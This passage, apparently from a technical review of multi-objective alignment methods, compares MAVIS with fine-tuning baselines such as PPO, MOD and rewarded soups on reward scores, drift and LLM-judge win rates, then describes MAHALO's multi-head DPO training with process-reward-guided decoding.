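| Helpfulness, 7B | 2.311 | 2.104 | 18.64 | 17.81 |
| Harmlessness, 7B | 2.656 | 2.459 | 4.65 | 4.23 |
| Humour, 7B | 2.376 | 2.362 | 3.78 | 10.43 |
| Summary quality, 7B | 1.746 | 1.585 | 9.73 | 7.91 |
| Faithfulness, 7B | −0.346 | −0.536 | 2.25 | 3.93 |
| Helpfulness, 13B | 2.542 | 2.452 | 24.11 | 24.19 |
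| Harmlessness, 13B | 2.772 | 2.762 | 11.32 | 11.40 |
| Humour, 13B | 2.465 | 2.481 | 9.20 | 12.14 |
| Summary quality, 13B | 1.630 | 1.563 | 10.56 | 10.22 |
| Faithfulness, 13B | −0.301 | −0.268 | 3.10 | 5.71 |

MAVIS achieved higher reward than PPO on eight of the ten rows. PPO was ahead on faithfulness and, by a small margin, on humour with the larger model, although Carleton and colleagues mention only the faithfulness result. MAVIS's best result may be on humour with the smaller model, where it achieved about the same reward as PPO with just over a third of the drift.

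MAVIS led PPO by 0.16 to 0.21 on four of the five objectives with the smaller model, but by at most 0.09 on any objective with the larger one. Part of the reason may be that Carleton and colleagues tuned PPO more carefully for the larger model, setting a separate target drift for each objective instead of using the same target for all of them. The comparison with MORLHF covers only the smaller model, where PPO was weakest relative to MAVIS.

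Drifts of 18 to 24 nats for helpfulness are also well beyond the 10 nats at which Mudgal and colleagues stopped, though the right limit may differ between models. Both MAVIS and PPO may have raised their helpfulness scores partly by exploiting the reward model that also produced the final scores.

### Tuning on the test prompts

The scores come from 100 test prompts with three responses each, while Shi and colleagues used 2,000 prompts for dialogue and summaries and 200 for their other reward comparisons. Carleton and colleagues give a standard deviation for each average, such as 0.046 for MAVIS's helpfulness on the smaller model. This is too small to be the spread of individual scores, so it probably measures variation between the three sets of responses. If so, it excludes the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

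More seriously, as with the PARM comparison, Carleton and colleagues kept training until MAVIS beat the baselines on the test prompts, which makes a win on those prompts close to guaranteed. Suppose MAVIS and a baseline were equally good, and each round gave MAVIS an independent, even chance of appearing better. After four rounds, the number used for helpfulness on the smaller model, the chance of at least one apparent win would be 94%. The actual rounds are not independent, because they reuse the same prompts. Extra training should also bring some real improvement, but new prompts would be needed to measure how much of the lead is real.

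MAVIS also used far more computation to generate its responses than the fine-tuned models did. By Han and colleagues' formula, MAVIS with a 7-billion-parameter base model and two value models needs nearly 14 times the computation of the base model alone, though the difference in time would be smaller. The comparison gave the fine-tuned models no extra samples, but with that much computation, one could generate 13 responses and keep the one with the highest weighted reward. If the rewards for a prompt are roughly normally distributed, this would raise the average by about 1.7 times their standard deviation.

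### What an independent judge preferred

Qwen 2.5 72B, the judge in the PARM comparison, also compared MAVIS's dialogue responses with those of each fine-tuned baseline, again in both orders and with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives the percentage of comparisons MAVIS won.

| Baseline | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 67.5 | 62 |
| MOD | 56.5 | 59.5 |
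| MOODPO | 35.5 | 62 |

With 100 prompts, the standard error is between 3.5 and 5 points, depending on how often the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. MAVIS's lead over rewarded soups is therefore clear on both models, but its lead over MOD on the smaller model could be due to chance. The judge results don't include MORLHF, so they provide no evidence about the method that should be strongest.

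MOODPO's win on the smaller model is as clear as most of MAVIS's wins. Carleton and colleagues reply that MOODPO's front matched MAVIS's at only one point there, so they don't expect it to serve all preferences better. That is a fair argument about steerability, since a user who wants unequal weights may be worse off with MOODPO, but it doesn't explain the judge's verdict at equal weights. The judge preferred MOODPO's responses almost two to one, even though the reward models scored them at best as high as MAVIS's. The fronts rely entirely on those reward-model scores.

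Carleton and colleagues conclude from MOODPO's poor steerability that putting weights in the prompt is a bad way to serve different preferences. This conclusion may be too broad, because they sampled all combinations of weights with equal probability during training. MAESTRO, which adapts that distribution, also puts the weights in the prompt and produced wide fronts.

With Llama 2 7B and nearly equal weights on all three dialogue objectives, the distilled version of MAVIS earned a weighted reward of 0.947, compared with 0.787 for rewarded soups. Rewarded soups scored higher only when helpfulness had a weight of 0.6, by 0.837 to 0.814. Rewarded soups also did best against MOD when helpfulness had a large weight.

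Other groups' results do little to show which approach gives the better trade-off. PARM's decoding did slightly better than MOPO's fine-tuning on Mistral 7B. The Swiss-Knife comparison probably contains a setup error. Son and colleagues tested up to ten objectives, but mainly against other decoding methods, so it is unclear whether decoding matches fine-tuning as the number of objectives grows.

### Training and decoding together

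A developer can also combine the two approaches by training a model for several objectives and then steering it during generation, as Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) do in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*. Their method, MAHALO, covers mathematics, human values such as helpfulness and honesty, and tutoring conversations.

The model has one shared body and a separate output layer, or head, for each objective. The body turns the text so far into a vector $h$, and head $i$ multiplies it by a matrix $W_i$ to score every possible next token. Each head learns from preference pairs for its own objective with a DPO loss, while all the losses update the shared body. During generation, the user's weights $w_i$ combine the scores:

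$$\pi(z\mid x,y_{\le t})=\mathrm{softmax}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\,W_i^{\top}h\Bigr)_z$$

Adding the heads' weighted scores before the softmax is the same as multiplying their probabilities raised to the powers $w_i$, which is MOD's rule. The sum also equals $\bigl(\sum_i w_iW_i\bigr)^{\top}h$, so averaging the heads' parameters, as rewarded soups would, gives the same distribution. Shi and colleagues had pointed out that the two methods agree when models differ only in a final linear layer. MAHALO therefore avoids the errors of averaging deeper layers, and it runs one model per token where MOD runs several. However, it separates the objectives less, because even with all the weight on one head, the response depends on a body trained on every objective.

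The decoding stage uses a process reward model, which scores each step of a response, such as one line of a solution. For mathematics, the training target for step $t$ of a solution with $n$ steps is

$$V_t=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(r_t+\gamma^{\,n_m-t}z_m\bigr)$$

Here $r_t$ scores the step itself, $M$ is the number of sampled completions, $n_m$ is the number of steps in completion $m$, and $z_m$ is 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the credit for steps far from the end. For example, with $\gamma=0.9$, a valid step has $r_t=1$ and may be four steps from the end. If three of its four completions reach a correct answer, its target is $1+0.9^4\times0.75$, or about 1.49.

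Subjective objectives have no reference answers to check against. When completions are easy to generate, a language model judges several of them, and the step counts as good if most are acceptable. Completing a tutoring conversation would require a real student, so the judge rates the unfinished conversation instead. For general questions with no clear steps, an ordinary reward model scores the partial response, although it was trained only on complete ones. At each step of generation, the decoder samples several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score for the chosen objective.

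Shen and colleagues report that changing the head weights shifts behaviour smoothly towards the chosen objective and leaves the other measures fairly stable. Guided decoding gave the largest gains where a program can check the answer, while training helped more with subjective objectives. This is plausible because decoding depends on an accurate scorer, and a scorer for mathematics can learn from answers known to be right or wrong.
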